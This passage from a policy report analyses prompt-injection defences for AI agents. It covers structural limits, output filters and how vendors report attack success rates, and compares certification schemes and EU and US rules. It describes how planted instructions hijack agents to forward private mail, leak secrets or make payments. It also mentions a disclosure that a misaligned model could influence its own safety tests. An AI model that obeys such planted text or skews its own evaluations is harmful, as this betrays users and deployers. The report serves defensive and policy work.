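- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If an email assistant can read strangers' messages, search the user's inbox and send replies, a planted instruction could make it forward private mail. The deployer could restrict any one of these abilities by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data or letting it write only to trusted recipients. An agent's abilities can also change during a session. For example, it could research on the web and then lose all outside communication before it opens internal files.

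If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. This requirement is the weakest part of the rule because people readily approve dangerous commands. Meta itself lists blind confirmation as a way the rule can fail. The rule also targets only the most serious consequences. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and the user's inbox but can't send anything complies with the rule, but could still give its user false information.

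### A filter that knows what to look for

A filter can also be a structural safeguard if it checks for something definite. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets, including an access token, in the standing instructions of a chatbot running Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. An automated attacker tried ten prompts per round and used the replies to improve its best attempts.

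Four of the defences told the model to protect itself, for example by putting security rules in its instructions or markers around the user's text. Each of these gave way between rounds 49 and 277. A screen on incoming prompts failed at round 39. The output filter, which blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions, lasted all 500 rounds. Deep and colleagues then ran it three more times alone and three times with the other defences, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of the length they describe would make 30,000.)

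The filter succeeded because the deployer knew the secrets in advance. There are endless ways to ask for an access token, but only one token, so ordinary software can compare every reply with it and catch any match, however the request was worded.

But the perfect score shows only that no secret got out word for word. The researchers detected leaks by looking for exact matches, much as the filter did, and they acknowledge that a reworded or encoded secret would have escaped both the filter and their own check.

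The other defences also did better together than the headline result suggests. With all of them on and the output filter removed, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale that gives 0.30 for each exact secret, so no secret got out word for word there either. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells this kind of testing.

The method doesn't extend to most of what an email agent must protect. Nobody can list every confidential fact in an inbox, and a sentence about next month's redundancies can be confidential in any wording. A fraudulent payment may contain no secret at all. For passwords and access tokens, Deep and colleagues recommend keeping them out of the model's instructions and letting separate software use them. This is better than a filter because a model can't reveal a token it never receives, so the deployer can fully prevent that one kind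 of leak.

### Objections to limiting the agent

The most obvious objection to these designs is that they remove much of what makes an agent useful. A user might ask an assistant to do whatever a landlord's email requests, but a planner that can't read the email can't plan the work. This caused most of the failed tasks in the Multi-CaMeL study. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because their next step depends on what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a version of CaMeL for such agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of larger commercial models.

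Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss of usefulness. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents can do safely. They expect an email assistant to lose little, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. The measurements above suggest that the loss depends heavily on the model, but it is likely to shrink as models get better at planning.

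Policies can also be wrong. People have to write and maintain them, which Debenedetti and colleagues list as a limitation of CaMeL. Willison still finds such rules hard to think through after two decades of experience in application security. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that a CaMeL policy checks each action as it happens, so it is poorly suited to rules about a whole sequence of actions. For example, a policy that allows payments below £1,000 might let a hijacked agent make two hundred payments of £999. The investment company would also need to limit the daily total.

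Even a correct policy fails if the software tracks the data incorrectly. Garby and colleagues found such errors in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program starts with a note reading "rich" and changes it if the customer's balance is low. CaMeL labels the note as secret only if the program changes it. When the balance is high, the note stays unchanged and CaMeL treats it as public, although it reveals that the balance is high. Programmers can fix such errors, and Garby and colleagues built an alternative system with computer-checked proofs that its tracking is correct.

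False content can mislead an agent that follows every rule, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The alternative system resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, and both failures involved the same task. The user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request, so the agent was doing what its user had asked. Garby and colleagues could block the attack by forbidding payments based on files, but then the agent couldn't pay genuine bills from files either. An accounts clerk faces the same problem with business email compromise, and a record of where a request came from won't help if the attacker has taken over the genuine source.

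False content can also change which branch of a legitimate plan an agent follows. If the plan is to accept a quotation below £5,000 and otherwise ask the manager, a supplier's page that shows a false price can make the agent accept without asking.

These objections show that structural safeguards leave some risk, but they aren't a reason to rely on better filters instead. A forged bill would be hard for a filter to catch too, because it looks like a real one, and a deployer can't use a filter to guarantee that a fooled agent will never delete a file.

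### An order of decisions

Suppose a firm wants an assistant to answer customers' emails and send them documents. It could take its decisions in this order:

1. **Decide what loss would be unacceptable.** The NCSC's August advice, as DIGIT reports it, is to settle how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk is acceptable before choosing controls. For this firm, sending one customer's contract to another would be unacceptable, but an occasional wrong brochure would not.
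2. **Ask whether the task needs an agent.** The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from four other countries helped to write, suggests considering lower-risk alternatives for repetitive work. Customers could download brochures from a web page.
3. **Remove every power the task does not require.** The assistant reads strangers' emails, so it should have a stranger's privileges. It can open public documents but not customers' contracts, and its instructions contain no passwords.
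4. **Put fixed limits on the powers that remain.** Ordinary software lets the assistant reply only to the person who wrote and caps the number of replies per day. An employee approves the few actions that would be hard to reverse, and there should be few enough for the employee to read each one properly.
5. **Compare the worst remaining outcome with the first decision.** If a hijacked assistant could still cause an unacceptable loss, the firm should not switch it on. The NCSC said in May 2026 that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.
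6. **Add partial mitigations.** These include a model that resists injection well, a filter on incoming mail and monitoring.

By the sixth decision, a successful attack can at most trigger misleading replies or the wrong brochure, up to the daily cap. As with the shop's vouchers, each attack the filter stops now prevents a small, fairly predictable loss for the firm.

The filter and the fixed limits also work better together. David C expects most attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, and recommends watching for failed uses of tools as an early sign. If an attacker gets past the filter and tries to open a contract, the fixed limits will stop them, and the failed attempt can alert the staff. The staff have more time to respond when the filter makes each attempt harder.

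If the firm later wants the assistant to change customers' bank details, it should go back to the third decision, however well the filter has performed.

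## What should a developer or vendor report about a partial defence?

A firm choosing a model or filter for its assistant usually has to rely on the vendor's figures. Often the vendor gives only a single percentage, such as the share of attacks the product stops. Even an accurate percentage can be of little use to the firm, because small details of the test can change it greatly.

### One model, from 0 to 78.6 per cent

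In February 2026, Anthropic published prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 in four kinds of work. One was graphical computer use, in which the agent looks at a screen and clicks as a person would. The table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded with extended reasoning on. A dash means Anthropic gave no figure.

| Kind of work | Attacker | Attempts allowed | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
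|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Browser | Automated | 10 | 2.1% | – |
| Tool use | Attacks from a competition | 100 | 21.7% | – |
| Graphical | Automated, older version | 200 | 0% | – |
| Graphical | Automated, stronger version | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Graphical | Automated, stronger version | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Anthropic could truthfully have advertised 0 per cent, and a competitor could truthfully have quoted 78.6.

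These figures are easy to misread even when all of them are available. The coding and graphical tests used different attacks, but VentureBeat wrote that moving "that same attack" from coding to a graphical system raised the success rate from zero to 78.6 per cent. The older graphical attacker's success rate had already fallen to zero against Opus 4.5, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to produce a stronger one. The older attacker's success rate was also zero against Opus 4.6 in graphical work. The results therefore can't show whether graphical work is riskier than coding. Anthropic also expects lower rates in real use, because the test used simplified scenarios in which the agent could always come across the planted text.

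The decimal points suggest more precision than the test had. Anthropic's later reports give 14 scenarios for the graphical test, and the February percentages fit that number, since 78.6 per cent is 11 of 14 and 57.1 per cent is 8 of 14. Attacks thus succeeded in three fewer scenarios with the safeguards than without them. With only 14 scenarios, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 78.6 per cent runs from about 49 to 95 per cent.

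### What a zero proves

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. To see what this rules out, suppose that attackers like those in the test could breach a share q of all scenarios of this kind. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that all 129 hold is (1 − q)¹²⁹. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023.

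If attackers could breach more than 2.3 per cent of such scenarios, a perfect score would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so 2.3 per cent is the upper 95 per cent bound. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives a quick estimate of this bound.

The bound depends on the scenarios being independent and typical. Anthropic chose them rather than sampling them at random from the web. If the 129 scenarios amounted to only 30 distinct situations, the bound would rise to 9.5 per cent.

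The number of attempts matters too. Each scenario had ten, making 1,290 in all. If all of these were independent, the bound would be 0.23 per cent per attempt, but it is doubtful that attempts on the same scenario are. Even with independent attempts, a success rate of 0.23 per cent would give a 21 per cent chance of at least one success in a hundred.

No calculation can extend the bound to attackers who work differently from those in the test. In July, Anthropic described the browser test as adaptive. In September, it published results from a version with 110 scenarios and explained that it had taken the attacks from tests on Opus 4.7, an older model, and reused them on newer ones. If the July attacks also came from tests on Opus 4.7, nobody had adapted them to Opus 5, and the zero came from a nearly static test.

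The Decoder reported the July result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article notes that the attack success rate was zero only with auto mode on, which undermines the headline. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Mythos 5 either, although attackers had breached it in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards. The older Opus 4.8 went from 81 breached scenarios to one. Auto mode seems to explain most of the result, and the difference between one breach and none is too small to show that Opus 5 solved the problem. In the September version, one attack succeeded against another Anthropic model, Fable 5, despite auto mode.

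A good score can quickly become out of date, as the coding results for Opus 5 show. Each test used the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario and no filter on what the agent read.

| Published | Attacker | Model answering | Scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Original | Opus 5 | 13 |
| September | Original | Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 | 27 |
| September | Stronger | Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 | 40 |

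A change in the attacker does not explain the rise from 13 to 27. For the September tests, Anthropic switched on a safeguard against hacking misuse that passes suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8, and that model gave 57 per cent of the valid responses. The rise from 27 to 40 came after Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer, on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers this attacker more powerful than a realistic one because it was trained on the scenarios in the test. But anyone who took 13 out of 40 as a limit on what attackers could do would have been wrong within six weeks.

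### Claims that a test can refute

Herley's *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) explains why more testing can never close this gap. One successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack that nobody has tried might work.

Herley argues that nobody can disprove a claim that a defence is necessary. If a vendor claims that its filter is sufficient to keep an agent safe, one breach disproves it. But if the vendor claims that no agent is safe without a filter, a critic would have to produce an agent that is safe without one, and no observation can show that any agent is safe. Herley warns that security measures pile up as a result, because a new attack can justify adding a measure but no evidence can justify removing one.

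Vendors can report a prediction that a test could contradict. For example, a vendor might predict that attackers who know how its filter works will succeed in fewer than one in ten of a customer's email scenarios within a hundred attempts. The customer can then hire someone to test that prediction.

A vendor should make clear which of its safety claims follow from the design and which rest only on the failure of the attacks it tried. Programmers trust parameterised queries because they understand how the queries work, not because many attacks have failed. Similarly, a deployer can know that an agent without an email tool can't send email through one.

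Anthropic wrote of both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 that it had "not found evidence of" a critical-severity jailbreak. This wording describes the result of a search. It would be true even if an undiscovered critical-severity jailbreak existed, and it leaves open whether Anthropic found less serious ones. No search could support the claim that a model "cannot be jailbroken", because that claim covers every possible attack.

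A company that spent one afternoon searching could truthfully use the same cautious wording. The wording is informative only if readers also know who searched, for how long and with what help.

Companies can be less careful in conversation. At a conference in July 2026, Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison in a discussion of auto mode that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The next month, Rehberger reported the attack that got past auto mode 80 per cent of the time.

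David C tells buyers to beware of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces it.

### What to put in the report

A deployer needs nine pieces of information to interpret an attack success rate.

1. **The unit.** When Gray Swan's stronger attacker faced Opus 5 with a filter on what the agent read, the success rate fell from 91 to 18 per cent of attempts. But the attacker still breached all 40 scenarios. The first measure matters to a deployer who loses a little with each success, and the second to one who can't afford a single success. Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.5 as a browser agent was a share of the attacks the model encountered. With 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, that means between 31 and 45 successes, which could all have been in one environment or spread over more than twenty.

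2. **The number of attempts and scenarios.** The graphical attacker's success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8 to 78.6 per cent between one attempt and 200. The number of scenarios shows how much of a difference between two products could be chance.

3. **Whether the attacker adapted.** A vendor should also state which version of the product the attacker adapted to. An attack perfected on last year's model is a fixed attack as far as this year's is concerned.

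4. **The attacker's effort.** A deployer wants to know how many hours or how much money the first success took, and what the attacker knew about the defence. Anthropic explains that the stronger coding attacker trained for longer, but gives no cost, so a deployer can't judge whether a criminal could afford the same.

5. **The setting.** This includes the kind of work, which safeguards were on and which model answered. In the September coding test with the original attacker, 95 per cent of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1 came from Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the test with the stronger attacker also came through the older model. Fable 5.1 resisted injection in all 2,826 requests it answered itself, but those were the requests that had not alarmed the hacking safeguard, so they may have been easier to resist. Customers get the whole arrangement and need the result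 for that.

6. **False positives.** Anthropic tested two generations of browser safeguards with Opus 4.6. Attackers breached one scenario in 389 with the older safeguards and three with the newer ones, so a buyer looking only at attacks might prefer the older. But the newer safeguards had a false positive rate fifteen times lower in real use. Anthropic gives only this ratio and not the rate itself, so a deployer still can't estimate how much legitimate work they would interrupt.

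7. **Who did the testing.** A vendor that tests its own product can choose a weak attacker or stop early. Anthropic also disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 to debug its evaluation software and analyse results under time pressure. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, though it saw no sign that this had happened.

8. **The date and version.** In November 2025, Anthropic reported a 63.0 per cent success rate against Opus 4.5 within a hundred attempts on Gray Swan's older benchmark. In February it gave 16.5 per cent for the same model. In between, it had helped to correct grading errors in the benchmark and stopped reporting attacks in which the user is the attacker. Someone comparing Opus 4.6 with the November figure would have seen a huge improvement, when the corrected results for the two models were fairly close.

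9. **Known failures.** Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks in its September test and judged them all to be in low-severity scenarios. A deployer also needs to know what the agent did, because a disclosure that is minor for one firm could be serious for another.

All this can fit in a paragraph. In an invented example, the maker of an email filter reports that two outside testers who knew how version 3 worked spent 80 hours each attacking it in March 2026, revising their attacks after every result. They breached 6 of 60 email scenarios within a hundred attempts each, and in one of them the agent sent an attachment to a stranger. The filter also blocked 40 of 20,000 harmless emails. This is less attractive than "stops 99 per cent of attacks", but a firm could use it to learn, for instance, that skilled attackers needed about 27 hours of work per breach, and that it should think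 carefully before letting the agent open contracts.

### Does a detailed report help attackers?

Publishing separate results for each setting shows attackers where a product is weakest. More technical detail can help them directly, as Amazon's published firewall rules may have done with React2Shell. But a vendor can report everything on the list without revealing any attack's wording or any filter's rules.

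Success rates are also more useful to customers than to attackers. An attacker can buy the product and find its weakest setting by trying a few. Most customers lack the skill to do this, but once they know which setting is weakest, they can keep the agent away from that kind of work.

Makers of ordinary software often keep a flaw quiet until they have fixed it. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a vendor that waited for one might never disclose a known failure. The vendor can instead publish what the agent did and which permission made the damage possible, and share the attack only with trusted testers.

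Keeping attacks secret can also make test results harder for developers to explain. Gray Swan did not show Anthropic the scenarios in its older benchmark, which helped keep the test independent. But when attacks succeeded more often against Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning (21.7 per cent) than without it (14.8 per cent), Anthropic couldn't examine the attacks to find out why.

Vendors may have a stronger motive for silence because candour brings bad publicity. When VentureBeat later compared what four developers published, Anthropic had given injection results for four kinds of work, OpenAI had given a single score from a test with known attacks, and Google had given none. Yet the headline was about Anthropic's browser agent, which attackers had hijacked 31 per cent of the time before safeguards engaged. A company that published nothing could not have received that headline. Buyers can reduce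 this unfairness by asking every vendor for the same information and treating a missing figure as a reason for doubt.

### When US regulators challenged the claims

In the United States, a company that exaggerates what its product can do may face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before advertising them. Three recent cases involved similar claims about AI products, though none of the products was a defence against prompt injection.

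Evolv sold AI-powered security scanners to schools and other venues, claiming that they could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In a November 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons and flagged items such as laptops and water bottles. In one incident, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had passed through a scanner. The settlement prohibited Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners could do and let some schools cancel their contracts. If schools had known in advance how often the scanners missed weapons and flagged harmless items, they could have decided whether they still needed bag searches.

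accessiBe claimed that its software could make any website comply with the international guidelines on access for disabled people. The FTC alleged in January 2025 that it could not, and that the company had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million. "Any website" is the kind of claim that one counterexample refutes, and the disguised reviews show why buyers need to know who did the testing and who paid for it.

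Workado advertised a tool as 98 per cent accurate at identifying AI-written text. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent testing found 53 per cent accuracy on general writing, barely better than chance. The FTC alleged that Workado had built the tool to classify academic writing but promoted it for a much wider range of text. Workado agreed not to make accuracy claims about such products without reliable evidence.

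All three companies settled, so these are the FTC's allegations, not a court's findings. Workado's case is the closest to prompt injection, because it was about the difference between the material a product was built for and the material customers would give it. A vendor that tests its filter on a list of known attacks, then advertises the score as protection against prompt injection in general, could face the same complaint.

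## What should a law or a certificate demand of a partial defence?

The FTC's cases began after customers had bought the products. A certificate is supposed to help buyers before they buy, since few of them can test a defence themselves. But it helps only if good products are more likely to get the certificate than bad ones.

### Seals that marked the worse websites

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a private organisation that certified privacy practices for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular websites to see whether the seal indicated a trustworthy site. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots gave each site a new email address, counted the junk mail it received, and installed the programs that sites offered to scan them for spyware.

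| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the rival BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

A visitor who saw TRUSTe's seal should have trusted the site less. By the rules of probability, a seal is good news only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

meaning that trustworthy sites are more likely to have one. In Edelman's data, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

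Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the people with the most reason to buy are the ones the seller should least want. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that sends spam can gain a lot. Careful checks would keep the spammer out, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it. It also earned a fee for each seal it issued and, as Edelman points out, nothing for rejecting an applicant. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints about its members and decided that none required a member to change anything.

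The figures don't prove that adverse selection was the whole cause, because some sites may have behaved worse after getting the seal. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and that some of the sites Edelman had named were no longer members. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But even without the four sites he named, 46 of the remaining 920 sites, or 5 per cent, would be untrustworthy.

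TRUSTe's point about privacy still matters. Its rules did not limit spyware or the number of emails a site could send, so a site could obey every rule and still infect a visitor's computer. Visitors seem to have taken the seal as a sign of good behaviour in general. Buyers could make the same mistake with an AI certificate that covers how a company stores data but not whether its agent resists prompt injection.

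BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely. Its better result is based on only three bad sites and could be luck, but it shows no sign of adverse selection. The checks were slow, and BBBOnLine reported only 631 privacy certificates in all. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

### Fifteen minutes with a drill

A burglar with enough time and the right tools can open any safe, so every safe is a partial defence. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, certifies safes without hiding this.

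For the TL-15 rating, two skilled testers attack a safe's door with tools such as drills and pressure devices. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches within 15 minutes, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe. For TL-30, the testers get 30 minutes and may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. Safe and Vault Store adds that the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take a sample safe apart before the test.

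A retailer's guide, Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, describes a TL-15 safe as offering "a limited degree of protection". The rating is still useful, because a jeweller whose guards arrive within ten minutes can work out whether 15 minutes is enough. The rating also shows which sides are covered, since ordinary TL-15 and TL-30 tests cover only the door and front face, and safes that resist attack on all six sides have "X6" in their rating. The highest class UL (2009) lists, TXTL-60X6, is for safes that resist torches, explosives and tools.

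### Scoring the attacker's effort

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards, does something similar for digital attacks. Evaluators give each attack points for what it requires of the attacker, and a product's rating depends on the easiest attack that works. In the general method, as described by the industry standards body GlobalPlatform (2026), an attack can get up to 19 points for time (for more than six months), 8 for expertise (for a team of several kinds of expert), 11 for inside knowledge of the product, and 10 for difficulty of access. It also gets points if it needs special equipment.

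Suppose an expert spends three weeks finding a prompt injection that makes an email agent forward private files. The expert uses an ordinary computer and public information, and practises on a private copy of the agent. Under the general method, this attack scores 6 points for expertise, 4 for time, and none for the other factors. The total of 10 is just enough for the agent to qualify as resistant to attackers of "basic" ability.

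If the expert then publishes the message, anyone can copy it in a minute. The attack now scores 1 point at most, and the agent no longer qualifies for any rating, although nobody has changed the agent.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of carrying it out, partly because someone may publish a script. It then adds the two scores. For an AI agent it would be better to report them separately, because thousands of criminals can use an attack that one person found. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks on connected devices "catastrophic".

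### What a rating for an AI agent would include

A rating modelled on the safe tests might read like this invented one:

> In March 2026, two specialists tested version 3.2 of the customer email assistant with its standard tools and filter. They had the design documents, worked for 40 hours each and spent £5,000 on automated attacks. They could not make the assistant send a file to anyone but the customer who had written in. The test covered emails and attachments, not web pages.

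The forbidden action corresponds to the six-inch hole, and the last sentence corresponds to "door and front face only". The rating includes the money spent on automated attacks as well as the hours, because a program can make thousands of attempts overnight. Ordinary software testing can already use a fixed budget of this kind. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard that sets evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work each task needs, so that an evaluation fits a planned time.

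The AI rating would be much more fragile than the safe's. A gang breaking into 1,000 TL-30 safes must visit each one and work on it for at least half an hour, or at least 500 hours in all. A new kind of drill might shorten the work, but somebody would still have to carry it to each safe. An attacker who needs 100 hours to find a message that fools the email assistant can send it that same afternoon to every firm that uses the product. The developer can also void the rating by accident, since an updated model may fail against attacks that the old one resisted.

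A certificate for an agent therefore needs an expiry date, and the certifier must be able to suspend it when somebody finds a new attack. The certificate should list the structural safeguards separately, because a new way of fooling the model wouldn't affect them. Buyers could then see which protections they can rely on for years and which might fail within days.

### European rules in December 2026

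The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those employers use for recruitment. The CV-scoring program from the start of this report would be covered, but a general email assistant probably would not. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity and be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour. Developers must include measures against manipulated inputs "where appropriate", but the article doesn't define "appropriate" numerically.

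Article 15 also requires developers to declare how accurate their systems are. Article 13 comes close to imposing a duty to disclose residual risk, because it requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity the developer has tested for and anything foreseeable that could reduce it.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, the National Law Review reports. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. One reason for the delay is that the official standards are late. A developer that follows such a standard can presume that it complies with the law. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to that month's update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

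The draft security standard, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), acknowledges that nobody can eliminate all the risks and offers no guarantee "against all possible attacks". It has clauses on adversarial testing, on what testers should assume the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. The acceptance criteria will matter most, because if developers can set their own pass mark, they could call whatever level their product reached "appropriate". Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* guide already lists evidence of cybersecurity testing as a yes-or-no item, so a developer could answer yes even if the test was weak.

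Another part of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026, deals directly with jailbreaks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A developer that did not intend this use still breaks the law if such material is a foreseeable result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Under the more lenient explanatory text, state-of-the-art safeguards are acceptable if they "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, taking account of foreseeable attempts to get round them. Lawmakers therefore accepted that a legal safeguard may be imperfect, but left regulators and courts to decide how much imperfection to allow.

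The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers who sign it agree that they will often need at least state-of-the-art measures and should keep assessing whether these work. They also set criteria for how much risk is acceptable and send a report to the EU's AI Office before release, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP. But the code's cybersecurity duties are about stopping people from stealing or leaking the model, according to ASIS International. The code also covers only models, not the agents that other companies build with them, so a firm choosing an email agent will learn little from it.

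### Baseline standards and American guidance

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, applies to AI systems in general and lists indirect prompt injection as a risk. It replaces TS 104 223, the earlier version on which David C based his advice. Its thirteen principles cover a system's whole life, from design and testing to monitoring and disposal. They mostly require a sound process, so a developer must test its system but does not have to reach a particular score. The standard also requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve. For prompt injection, that duty should apply to every developer of an agent that reads outsiders' text.

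American federal guidance is voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) advises organisations to evaluate a system's security and document the remaining risks to buyers and users. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has concentrated on better tests. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), which the centre published under its former name, the US AI Safety Institute, describes attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The centre advises testers to keep developing new attacks and to measure how often attacks succeed over repeated attempts.

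| Rule | Must a measure exist? | Must it reach a result? | Must anyone disclose the remaining risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Where appropriate | An "appropriate" level | Yes, in the instructions for use |
| AI Act, ban on sexual images | Yes | Reliable prevention | No |
| EU code for general-purpose models (voluntary) | Yes, often state of the art | A risk limit the developer sets | To the AI Office |
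| ETSI baseline standard (voluntary) | Yes | No | Unresolved threats, to operators |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Yes | No | Yes, in documents for the organisation's own use |

None of these rules sets a maximum attack success rate or a maximum loss. A maximum loss is easier to justify than a single maximum success rate for all products, which would make little sense because the same rate can be harmless for a shop's voucher assistant and ruinous for a payment agent.

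### Certifiers who pay for their mistakes

Private companies are also certifying AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched its AIUC-1 certificate in 2025, which combines an audit of a company's controls with repeated adversarial testing by outsiders. The underwriting company also arranges insurance for agents, which could correct the incentive that Edelman found at TRUSTe. A certifier that has to pay when an agent fails has a reason to turn bad applicants away. But this works only if the certifier bears a good share of the losses. If it earns commission while other insurers pay the claims, its incentives are closer to TRUSTe's.

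Many insurers would prefer not to cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A company whose insurer adopts one may have no cover when its AI agent causes harm.

Shared weaknesses give insurers good reason to be nervous. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing £1 million through its agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20, so it can cover the risk with reserves of a few tens of millions. If all the firms use the same agent and one message fools them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. The average is £10 million a year in both cases, but in the second case the insurer would probably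 go bankrupt.

### Should the law require a filter?

A rule that every agent must have a filter would be easy to write and cheap to enforce. It would help most at small firms that would otherwise have no protection, and it could make bulk attacks unprofitable, as spam filters may have done for some campaigns. People harmed by a firm's agent don't choose its defences, so they have a reason to want a legal minimum.

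It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a filter is running than to find out what it misses. The payment card rule on firewalls had the same weakness. If any filter satisfies the law, firms that care only about compliance will buy the cheapest, and vendors of better ones will struggle to recover their costs. If the law instead approved a single good filter, an attack that got past it would work against everyone. Lawmakers might also find a filter requirement hard to repeal because, as Herley argued, no evidence can show that a security measure is unnecessary.

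Instead of requiring a filter, the law could require a result, such as a maximum success rate for attacks by skilled testers. This is better, but it would need a different limit for each kind of work, and new attacks would keep making test results outdated. A filter requirement makes most sense as a minimum for mass-market products, where each failure does little harm.

### Should the law limit the harm?

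Bank cards show how a limit can work. Under EU rules from 2018, people can make contactless payments of up to €50 without a PIN. The bank must ask for one when the payments since the last check exceed €150, or after five in a row, depending on which limit it uses. A thief can therefore spend only a small amount with a stolen card, even if the bank has no software that recognises thieves.

A similar law could forbid an agent that reads outsiders' messages to pay more than a set amount per day, or to delete records permanently, without a separate check. An inspector could test this by ordering the agent to do either and seeing whether the software blocks it. The result would not depend on how the inspector worded the order, so a new attack could not invalidate it.

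Much of the harm can't be measured in money, so a law can't set a €50 limit on leaks of medical records. It could forbid agents to send such records to outsiders, but some clinics need to send them. Strict policies nearly halved the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed, and lawmakers who know little about a trade could easily write worse ones. Human checks also fail if people approve everything. A limit on each agent doesn't limit the total loss either. If each agent can pay £1,000, one message that fools 10,000 agents could still cause £10 million in losses.

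These objections are strong against a general law for all agents, but much weaker against a law that covers only a few actions that are easy to define and hard to reverse, such as large payments from accounts that hold other people's money. A legal limit on those actions gives more protection than any filter requirement could, because it holds even when an attack succeeds.

### Is disclosure enough?

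A duty to disclose would leave the decision to the deployer, who knows what the agent can access. The shop and the investment company could read the same report on a filter and correctly make opposite decisions. If the law required the items on the earlier reporting list, vendors could no longer advertise only their best number, and an honest vendor would not be the only one publishing its failures. A regulator such as the FTC would also have a definite claim to check if a report were false.

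Disclosure does little for people who never see the report. A firm's assistant might send one customer's contract to another, though the first customer had no say in which assistant the firm bought. Even deployers may skip the details. Sites displayed TRUSTe's seal to win people's trust, while TRUSTe's terms prohibited those people from relying on its certificates.

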